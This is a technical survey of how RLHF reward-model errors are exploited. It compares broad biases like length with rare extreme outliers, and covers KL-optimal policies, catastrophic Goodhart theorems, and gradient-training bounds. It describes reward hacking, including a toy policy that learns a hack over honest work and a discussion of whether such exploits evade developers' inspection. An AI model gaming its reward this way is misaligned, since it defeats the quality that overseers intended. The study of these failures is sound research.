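# Which reward-model errors gradient training exploits: broad biases or rare outliers

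## How a learned reward trains a language model, and two ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. The score only estimates those qualities, and where the estimate is too high, the language model can get more reward without improving. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization.

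A reward model can score many answers slightly too high, such as all the long ones, or it can score a few strange strings far too high, even though hardly any model would write them. Theoretical work on perfect optimizers has shown that the rare, large errors can matter most, but people who train models mostly report broad biases such as the one toward length. Which kind of error does ordinary gradient-based training exploit, and why?

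### From comparisons to a score

Most later work follows the method used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI team first fine-tuned a pretrained model on answers that people had written. They then had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced a large set.

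Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The reward model is normally a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

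That formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the human demonstrations. The formula also puts no direct constraint on responses that never appeared in a comparison. The network still scores any string, but its score for a string unlike anything the labelers saw is an extrapolation. The comparisons themselves are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

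Developers still train on reward-model scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open model whose last training stage maximizes the score of a publicly available reward model, with a penalty on length. Many developers now skip the reward model when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains this choice as a way to avoid "a separate reward model whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

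In this report, the proxy reward is the score that training uses, and the true reward is the quality that the score should measure. The reward error of a response is its proxy reward minus its true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes proxy reward from true reward, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as true utility plus an error term. The true reward is an idealization. Labelers disagree with each other and with researchers, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that this makes the notion of a ground truth problematic.

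### From a score to an update

The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base policy is the model before reinforcement learning begins, usually after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Training then repeats a short loop, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes stage by stage.

The policy writes several complete responses to a prompt, choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model scores each finished response. The training program subtracts an average from each score, and the remainder is the response's advantage: how much better it did than the policy usually does on that prompt. Finally the program changes the policy's parameters θ according to the rule

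change in θ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, A the advantage and p(y | x) the probability that the policy assigns to y. The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. The slightly changed policy then generates new responses and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

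These are called policy-gradient methods, and they differ mainly in how they compute the average and how they limit the step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains another network to predict the average. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction, PPO stops moving it further that way until the next batch of responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used in both *Rufus-Air* and Mellum2, instead takes the average over a group of responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the extra network. It then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

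During training, the reward model scores only the responses the policy writes, so a response that never comes up has no effect on the update, however high its score would have been. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that makes an answer about kettles longer may also lengthen an answer about tax law.

If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, subtracting the average reward removes the error entirely. Errors can mislead training only when they differ between responses to the same prompt.

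### The KL penalty and the ideal policy

With reward as the only goal, the best possible policy would write the single highest-scoring response to each prompt and nothing else, as Korbak and colleagues observe. Fluency and variety would go, even if the reward model were perfect. Developers therefore often add a charge for moving away from the base policy, which they measure by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing p₀ for the base policy, the divergence on a prompt x is

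KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes large when p often produces responses that p₀ almost never did. The goal of training is then to maximize

average of r(x, y) under p − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a smaller β lets training change the policy more to increase reward.

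If one could choose any distribution at all, this problem would have an exact answer:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rearranged into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when p equals q, so q maximizes the objective. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula for q with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that no other policy does equally well.

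The KL-optimal policy q reweights the base policy by multiplying each response's probability by an exponential function of its reward. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). If β is 0.1 and A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, the odds increase by a factor of about 150.

Actual training only approximates q. The formula covers every possible response, while a training run uses a finite sample. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent q exactly. PPO and GRPO also maximize stand-ins for the objective, a difference that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges and then sets aside. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and Lambert reports that many who train reasoning models now switch the KL penalty off, in which case q is not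 the target. These gaps matter unless the policy ends up near q anyway, which is far from obvious when the reward model has extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems concern what the KL penalty permits, say that the actual outcome depends on training dynamics.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it changes no parameters. A program draws n responses from a fixed policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers like it as a point of comparison because it selects responses without any learning. It can return only one of the n responses it drew, so a response with a very small probability P appears among them about n · P of the time.

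### Two reward models, each wrong in its own way

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and two imaginary reward models score the possible responses. The first judges the advice correctly but adds 0.1 points for every sentence, on this prompt and all others. The second scores every response correctly except one string of twenty unrelated tokens, which is worthless as an answer but gets 1,000 points when the prompt is about kettles.

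The first reward model has a broad bias, a modest reward error that varies smoothly with a common feature across many responses and prompts. The second has an isolated outlier, a very large reward error confined to responses that the base policy almost never produces. Similar errors occur in practice. Lambert's examples of over-optimization include verbose, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

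In one round of training, the policy might write four equally good answers, each worth 2 points, with 3, 5, 6 and 10 sentences. The first reward model, which has the broad bias, scores them 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 and 3.0. The average is 2.6, so the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4, and the update makes the ten-sentence answer more probable and the three-sentence answer less probable. Best-of-4 would also return the ten-sentence answer. The KL-optimal policy also favors longer answers. With β at 0.1, each additional sentence multiplies a response's probability by about 2.7 relative to an equally good response without it.

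The methods give different results for the isolated outlier. If the base policy gives each of the twenty tokens a chance of one in a million, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. Under the KL-optimal policy with β = 0.1, a lead of about 28 points over the sensible answers would still give the string as much probability as all of them together, and at 1,000 points it would get nearly all the probability. But a training run that sampled a billion responses from the base policy would produce the string an expected 10⁻¹¹¹ times, and best-of-n would miss it for any n that a computer could handle.

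This is not yet enough to predict what training does, because the policy moves away from the base policy as it learns and real reward errors are rarely as simple as these.

### Size, probability and breadth

The two imaginary reward models differ in three respects at once, and the contrast between "broad" and "isolated" runs them together.

One difference is the size of the error, a few tenths of a point against a thousand. The effect of an error depends on its size relative to β in the KL-optimal policy, and relative to the spread of scores within the group in GRPO. Because GRPO divides by that spread, a small error can have a large effect. The four kettle answers differ only in length, so their advantages after the division are about −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6, and they would be exactly the same if the bonus were 10 points per sentence instead of 0.1. The division also limits the effect of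 a single extreme score. If fifteen responses in a group of sixteen score alike and the last one scores far higher, its advantage is about 3.9, whether the reward model gave it a hundred points or a million.

Another is the probability of the affected responses under the current policy, which changes during training. A forty-sentence answer about kettles may be very rare at the start, but a policy that has drifted from six sentences to twenty will write one far more often. The bonus per sentence rewards each increase in length along the way. The reward doesn't lead the policy gradually toward the nonsense string, because by construction a string with nineteen of its twenty tokens right earns nothing extra.

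The last is breadth, or whether the same feature causes the error on many prompts. Length raises the reward on every question, while the nonsense string raises it only on questions about kettles. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, an error that recurs across them can repeatedly push those parameters in the same direction.

An error's size, its breadth across prompts, and the rarity of the responses it affects need not go together. For example, a stock phrase might add five points to the reward on any prompt, even though the base policy writes it only once in 100,000 responses. This error is large and broad, but a run of a million samples would contain only about ten of the affected responses. Or the reward model might overrate a popular misconception about one historical event by two points. The base policy may well write the misconception in half of its answers to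 that question, but the error doesn't raise the reward on any other prompt. Neither case fits the definition of a broad bias or of an isolated outlier.

Where a developer should look for reward-model errors depends on whether size, probability or breadth decides which ones training exploits. If size decides, the danger lies in extreme scores, and someone has to search for them among strings that no model has yet written. If probability decides, reading what the current policy writes will reveal most of the errors that matter. If breadth decides, even an error too small to notice in any single answer deserves attention. In the existing theory, Kwa and colleagues start from size, in the form of heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, while Shang and colleagues start from the probability of a response, which scales its contribution to the policy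 gradient.

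## Proofs about ideal policies: why rare extreme errors can dominate

In the kettle example, a reward lead of about 28 points was enough to offset the nonsense string's probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer. If a reward model's errors on rare responses are large enough, the extra reward can therefore far exceed the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. Its true reward then stays at the base policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

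### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the base policy receives a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if e^(at) · F(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Power laws such as F(t) = t⁻² meet this condition, but normal and exponential distributions do not.

The proof builds the new policy directly. Pick a high threshold t and scale up every response that scores above it by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t. Scale everything else down slightly to make room. Each of the favored responses scores more than t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most roughly

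(c/t) · log(1 / F(t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at c, which can be any number. With the exponential tail F(t) = e^(−t), log(1/F(t)) is exactly t, so the cost stays near c as the threshold rises.

The argument so far concerns a distribution of scores, but a language model writes tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models using two facts about text generation: adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy can therefore choose each token with the probability that the rescaled distribution assigns it given the text so far, and its finished responses will follow that distribution exactly.

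If the true reward has a light tail under the base policy, then as a policy's KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero, its average true reward must approach the base policy's. Its proxy reward can still go to infinity. This result doesn't assume that the error is independent of the true reward. The "catastrophe" is that optimization fails to improve the true reward, which is milder than the word suggests. An earlier forum version of the paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, it can end up below the base policy's and could even fall to minus infinity.

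The formula for the KL-optimal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalizing constant Z(x), the base policy's average of exp(r/β), is then infinite at every β. No policy is optimal in this case, because for any policy there is another that does better.

### A power law in numbers

Suppose that, for some prompt, the fraction of responses with a reward above t is F(t) = t⁻² for t above 1. Then one response in a hundred scores above 10, and one in a trillion scores above a million. The responses that score above any such t have an average reward of 2t.

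Now raise the probability of scoring above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵. Those responses average two million points, so the policy's average reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence is 10⁻⁵ · log(10⁷), less about 10⁻⁵ for the slight shrinking of everything else, which comes to 0.00015. At β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.000015 points out of a gain of 20. Other thresholds give the same gain at different prices:

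| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | about 20 | 0.08 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | about 20 | 0.01 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | about 20 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | about 20 | 0.000002 |

If the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 can move its average by at most about 0.017, so nearly all of the 20 points are error.

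In the rows where the exploit incurs a smaller penalty, it is also harder to find. The base policy would have to write about 10¹² responses to produce one that scores above a million points, and about 10¹⁶ to produce one above a hundred million. The theorem doesn't include these sample counts because it compares finished distributions, not the steps an algorithm might take to get from one to the other.

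### Light-tailed, independent errors

The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. As β shrinks toward zero, Kwa and colleagues show, the true reward of the KL-optimal policy grows without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper bound to begin with. Their proof splits the policy's responses at the median reward. The formula for the KL-optimal policy gives a shorter argument. Write V for the true reward and X for the error. The policy multiplies each response's probability by

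exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

If the error X is independent of the true reward V, the factor exp(X/β) does not change the distribution of V. The policy therefore reaches the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, but its KL divergence is larger.

For example, let V and X both be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let β be 0.1. The true reward and the error each rise by 10 points. The proxy reward again rises by 20, but now half of that gain is true reward, and the KL divergence is 100 instead of 0.00015. The argument requires Z(x) to be finite at every β, which is the case for normal tails. A reward with the tail e^(−t) is light-tailed by the definition above, but it has no KL-optimal policy when β is 1 or less.

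### Keeping only the high scorers

Kwa and colleagues also drop the KL penalty and study an optimizer that samples responses from the base policy and keeps those scoring above a threshold t. Best-of-n with a large n does something similar. They again assume that error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than the true reward's by more than a factor of t, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the base policy's average as t rises. If the error's tail is light enough, that average grows without limit.

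The result depends on how much a higher true reward raises a response's chance of being kept. If the filter keeps only responses that score above 100, a response with a true reward of 0 needs an error above 100, and one with a true reward of 1 needs an error above 99. When the probability of an error above t follows the power law t⁻², the better response is only 2% more likely to be kept, so the filter hardly selects for quality. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the better response is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to be kept.

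Both results describe a limit. At moderate strength, a threshold is much safer than the KL-optimal policy. Keeping only the top 1% of responses makes any one response at most 100 times more probable, so a one-in-a-trillion response becomes a one-in-ten-billion response, however high it scores. The KL-optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, without a fixed cap.

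### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. It is also hard to weaken, as they show with an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for the rest. Far more responses pass a high threshold because of a large error on a mediocre answer than because of exceptional quality. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of the responses that pass approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit works out to 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass, but either way the true reward stops growing.

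Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption for the threshold optimizer and solved two cases. In one, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the threshold m is high, the kept responses have an average true reward of about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, so a exceeds b and the fraction is always positive. In this case, which they call benign, true reward keeps rising with the threshold even as its correlation with the proxy among the kept responses falls to zero.

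Without that assumption, the fraction can turn negative. Let a be 1, b be 4 and c be −1.5, so that errors are larger than differences in quality and tend to favor worse answers. The formula then gives −0.25, which means that each extra point on the threshold lowers true reward by a quarter of a point, even without a heavy tail. A reward model that strongly rewards padding, where padding makes answers worse, would behave like this, and its error would look much more like a broad bias than an isolated outlier.

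In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard for a learned reward eventually lowers the true one. This decline should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, yet the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because high-error responses also tend to be bad ones.

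In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors fall on the worst responses. The true reward has an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. If the error's tail falls as t⁻², as in the power-law example, the responses that score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001. Optimization therefore drives the true reward to its minimum, lower than it would be without optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose the joint distribution to produce this outcome, so the result proves that such a collapse is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

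Majka and El-Mhamdi's example also complicates the usual ranking of errors by tail weight, in which optimization goes from useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). In their heavy-tailed case, a lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad response.

### Other penalties and bounded rewards

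The KL divergence lets the cheap exploit through because it takes the logarithm of each probability ratio before averaging. In the power-law example, the policy makes some responses ten million times more probable, and the logarithm reduces that factor to 16. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. At order 2 it is

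log Σ p(y | x)² / p₀(y | x)

which averages the ratios themselves and takes the logarithm afterwards. The policy that moved the million-point responses from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ has a Rényi divergence of about 4.6, some 30,000 times its KL divergence. The other rows of the table also come to 4.6, so moving further out no longer makes the exploit cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. Tails with θ below 1 count as heavy. A power law is heavier than any of these, but Hölder's inequality gives a similar guarantee for the t⁻² example at any Rényi order above 2. They also prove that the reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = 1/2, going from a thousand samples to a million roughly quadruples that bound. In their experiments with artificially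 heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to attack a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than KL penalties did.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists two simpler remedies. A developer can cap how much more probable any response may become, as the 1% threshold did above, or keep every reward within a fixed range. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the KL-optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most e²⁰, or about 500 million, so a one-in-a-trillion response could rise to at most about one in 2,000. Bounding rewards has a drawback when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

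### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that certain bad policies exist and score well. Kwa and colleagues describe these as "just one family of high-performing policies" and think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. The true reward might then rise too, because only a small KL divergence keeps it at the base level.

They do expect trouble in some setups, such as a cap on the KL divergence. In their informal argument, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Under the cap, it can make the exploits more extreme only by giving up quality or exploiting less often. Suppose that exploits contribute 1,000 points to the average reward and quality contributes 2. Giving up all of the quality lowers the average reward by 2 points, while exploiting half as often lowers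 it by 500, so the policy would give up quality. This argument considers only which choice would earn more reward, and again leaves out whether the policy could find the exploits.

There is also a technical gap. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues answer that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it follows such a distribution up to large enough values. The third row of the table, for instance, requires a reward model that gives some text a million points. In the forum version, they consider such extreme values more plausible for rewards tied to the outside world, such as the wealth of an autonomous agent that might hack its own bank account, or for a physics simulator with bugs that produce values thousands of times higher than normal.

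The forum version originally warned that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching what it does. The sharpest objection came from a reader, who replied that a policy could learn this behavior only if some of the extreme responses came up during training, where developers could see them. A person checking a small sample might miss them, but if their rewards were high enough to change the policy despite their rarity, they would be trivial to catch as outliers. The reader speculated that a model that had come to pursue reward as such might be an exception, because it might work out how the reward function behaves and produce an extreme response it had never tried.

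In the power-law example, the policy exceeds a million points about once in 100,000 responses. Someone who read a thousand of its responses would probably miss the problem, since the chance of seeing even one such response is about 1%. Sorting a log of ten million training responses by reward would put about a hundred of them at the top, far above ordinary responses, 99% of which score below 10.

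The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future forms of reinforcement learning that people might not be able to inspect and that optimize better, even for situations that never arise in training. For example, an agent might simulate situations internally without ever acting them out in full. The author had no particular sense that the field was moving that way. The reader's objection still holds for methods that update only on responses the policy has written.

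## Proofs about gradient training: why rarely sampled errors hardly count

In the formula for the KL-optimal policy, reward appears in an exponent, so a high enough score can make up for any degree of rarity. In a policy-gradient update, reward is only a multiplier, so a response's expected effect on the policy is proportional to its probability times its advantage. A response that is a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times the advantage to have the same effect. At a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, a reward error would have to be absurdly large to affect ordinary training.

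### Probability times advantage

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and give each response y an adjustable number f(y), called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(f(y)) / Σ exp(f(z))

with the sum running over all responses z. Language models use the same function to choose each token, but applying it to whole responses keeps the algebra short. Raising f(y) slightly increases p(y) at the rate p(y) · (1 − p(y)) and lowers every other p(z) at the rate p(y) · p(z). The policy's average reward is J = Σ p(z) · r(z), so its derivative with respect to f(y) is

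p(y) · r(y) − p(y) · Σ p(z) · r(z) = p(y) · (r(y) − J) = p(y) · A(y)

Gradient training raises each logit in proportion to the product of its probability and advantage. Researchers at Geodesic, an AI alignment group, derive the same expression for a toy model of reinforcement learning.

Suppose the four kettle answers from the first section each had a probability of 1/4. The logit of the ten-sentence answer, which has an advantage of 0.4, would rise at a rate of 0.1. The logit of the nonsense string, with a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ and an advantage of about 1,000, would rise at a rate of 10⁻¹¹⁷. The string would need a reward of about 10¹¹⁹ points for its logit to rise as fast as the long answer's.

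A KL penalty makes little difference here, because it replaces r(y) with r(y) − β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) but leaves the factor p(y) in place. If every response has its own logit, exact training stops only where these adjusted rewards are all equal, which is at the KL-optimal policy. The theorems about ideal policies therefore describe where such training would end up, but not how long it would take to get there.

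Suppose there is no KL penalty, and one response starts with a small probability p and scores D points more than all the others, which score equally and have similar probabilities. Its probability then grows at a rate of about D times its own square, and it takes over after a time of about 1 / (D · p). One unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred steps at 0.01. The time is about 100 for a response that starts with a probability of 1% and a lead of one point, and about 10¹¹⁷ for the nonsense string. Growth is slow at first, and the probability has only doubled by the halfway point.

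### Improbable errors with exact gradients

Shang and colleagues analyze a somewhat richer policy, in which the logit of a response is the inner product of a fixed feature vector φ(y) and the trainable parameters θ. They let training proceed in infinitely small steps, with the exact gradient of the average proxy reward at each moment. The logit of y then changes at the rate

p(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ p(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

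where the sum runs over all the other responses z. The first term is the response's own contribution, the product derived above multiplied by the squared length of its feature vector. The second comes from other responses whose features overlap with those of y.

Errors on responses that the reward model scores below the policy's initial average reward usually do no harm. Under exact gradients, the average proxy reward never falls, because it changes at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Such a response therefore has a negative advantage throughout training, and its own term always pushes its probability down. For example, if the initial average is 0, giving a bad answer −0.4 instead of the correct −0.9 will usually be harmless. The error could matter if other, high-scoring responses had very similar features. Underrating the best response could also matter, because training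 would then push that response down.

Their next result concerns rarity. Suppose that the proxy reward and the true reward differ only on some set of responses, which together have probability P under the base policy. Train one policy on each reward, starting from the same parameters. Up to time T, the two policies stay within a distance ε of each other, provided that

P ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Δ is the largest reward error in the set, and it is at most 2 because all rewards lie between −1 and 1. B is the length of the longest feature vector. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses.

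Rare responses have little effect on training even when gradients are exact and every response contributes to every update, because the softmax function multiplies each contribution by the response's probability. This proposition is stronger than the usual explanation, which is that a training run never samples rare responses.

The proof has three steps. First, advantages cannot exceed 2 in size, so no logit moves faster than 2B², and the probability of the error set grows by at most a factor of exp(4B²T). Second, at the same parameters, the gradients for the two rewards differ by at most 2BΔ times the probability of the error set, so they are nearly equal while that probability is small. Third, this small difference moves the two policies' parameters apart, which adds a further gradient difference of up to 6B² times the distance between them. This effect compounds by a factor of at most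 exp(6B²T). Adding the two exponents gives the 10B²T in the condition.

### How much training the guarantee covers

The condition is strict because of the exponential. If B is 1, the reward gap Δ is at its maximum of 2 and the allowed distance is 0.01, the error set can have a probability of at most 0.01 · exp(−10T). For comparison, the last column of the table follows a policy with only two responses, which score 1 and −1, start out equally likely and have unrelated features of length 1.

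| Training time T | Largest probability of the error set | Probability of the better of two responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72% |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 94% |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 97% |

By the time the policy has nearly solved the easiest possible problem, the guarantee covers only errors with a combined probability below about 10⁻²⁴. Some strings are still that rare. Four tokens with a one-in-a-million chance each have a joint probability of 10⁻²⁴, and the guarantee covers the twenty-token kettle string until T reaches about 27. It covers the stock phrase, which the base policy writes once in 100,000 responses, only until about T = 0.7. It never covers a length bias, because that affects nearly every response.

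However, an error doesn't necessarily begin to matter once training passes the limit. The bound allows for the worst case, in which responses with overlapping features raise a rare response's probability as fast as mathematically possible. A one-in-a-million response could then become common by about T = 3.5. If its features are unrelated to those of other responses, the earlier formula gives a time of several hundred thousand, even with the maximum lead of 2 points. The proposition is therefore safe but very loose for isolated outliers, and it guarantees almost nothing about rare responses that share features with common ones.

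The proposition's guarantee is also weak for heavy-tailed errors. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 has the same effect as training for 1,000 times as long, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as the reward range grows. An error of a million points would make it useless almost as soon as training began. The proposition therefore does not contradict the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, whose exploits need rewards of that kind. In their power-law setting, the responses above a million points have a combined probability of 10⁻¹² and an average reward of two million, so their total push on the policy is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is small compared with the push from ordinary answers, but it is two million times the probability of those responses.

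### Likely but mediocre responses

Shang and colleagues prove that, even among probable responses, training can settle for a long time on one that is merely above average instead of moving toward the best.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, as in the paper's simulations. Their starting probabilities are 5% for the best response, 50% for the mediocre one and 45% for the rest combined. The average reward is 0, so the best response has an advantage of 1 and the mediocre one 0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives pushes of 0.05 and 0.4. The mediocre response therefore becomes more probable relative to the best one, even though its reward is lower.

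As the mediocre response comes to dominate, the average reward rises toward 0.8 and the advantage of the best response shrinks toward 0.2. If the probability of the best response has fallen to 1% by then, its push is only about 0.002. Training has nearly stopped, although the gradient still points toward the best response. The outcome changes if the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward then starts at −0.9, the best response's push starts at 0.095, and the mediocre response becomes less likely from the beginning.

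The theorem compares training times in these two cases. Let s be the starting probability of the best response. When the mediocre response gets its proper score, reaching a near-best average takes at least a constant times s^(−14/13). When it gets the lowest score, the time is at most another constant times s⁻¹. The difference grows without limit as s approaches zero, so a likely but mediocre response can delay training for arbitrarily long. Giving that response the lowest score is an error that avoids this delay, which is the sense in which the paper's title says a reward error can be beneficial.

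However, the two powers are close and the constants differ greatly, so with the rewards above and a tolerance of 0.1, the detailed theorem guarantees a longer delay only when s is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The simulations are better evidence that the effect matters at ordinary probabilities. In them, the policy concentrates on the mediocre response and stagnates there, for longer when the best response starts out rarer. The pattern is similar with gradients estimated from samples. Overlapping features can shorten the delay or make it permanent.

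The theorem uses only the scores given in training, so it also applies when those scores are wrong. The "best" response could be an isolated outlier, a worthless string with the highest proxy reward, and the "mediocre" one could be a padded answer that the reward model modestly overrates. The policy would then concentrate on the padded answer and could stay there for a very long time, even though the outlier scores higher. A corollary covers the opposite case, where the highest-scoring response really is the best and a common bad answer gets a middling score. This error never makes the bad answer optimal, but it can delay training for just as long.

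Something similar happens with language models when a program can check the answer. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When the model started out much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, it could end up learning only that one with half points, but could learn both with the stricter reward. The two rewards usually worked about equally well when the instructions were similarly easy. In some runs with one easy and one hard instruction, however, the model quickly learned both from half points, even where the stricter reward failed.

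Geodesic's toy model has the same competition, here between attempting a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, and using a hack that always gets full reward. If the two start out equally likely, exact-gradient training leads the policy to the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the policy first learns the honest solution, then turns sharply toward the hack with enough further training. In the continuous-time version of the model, the policy always ends up choosing the option with the highest reward, so a low starting probability delays the hack but doesn't prevent it.

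### Reward that separates common responses

The size of an update also depends on how much the reward differs among the responses the policy writes. The usual measure is the reward variance on a prompt, which is the average squared advantage, Σ p(y) · A(y)². When every response has its own logit, the squared length of the gradient is Σ p(y)² · A(y)², which can't exceed the variance because no probability exceeds 1. So a reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write produces almost no gradient.

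Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this from the first moment of training to its whole course. For policies that generate one token at a time, they show that the higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise any reward, proxy or true, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

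An isolated outlier adds very little to the variance. In the kettle example, the length bonus produces a variance of 0.065 among the four answers, and the nonsense string adds about 10⁻¹¹⁴. One of Razin and colleagues' proofs uses a reward model that consists only of an outlier, with a high score for one response and the same low score for every other. A policy that already writes the high-scoring response fairly often learns it quickly, but a policy that gives it negligible probability can take arbitrarily long, however well the same reward model works for the first policy.

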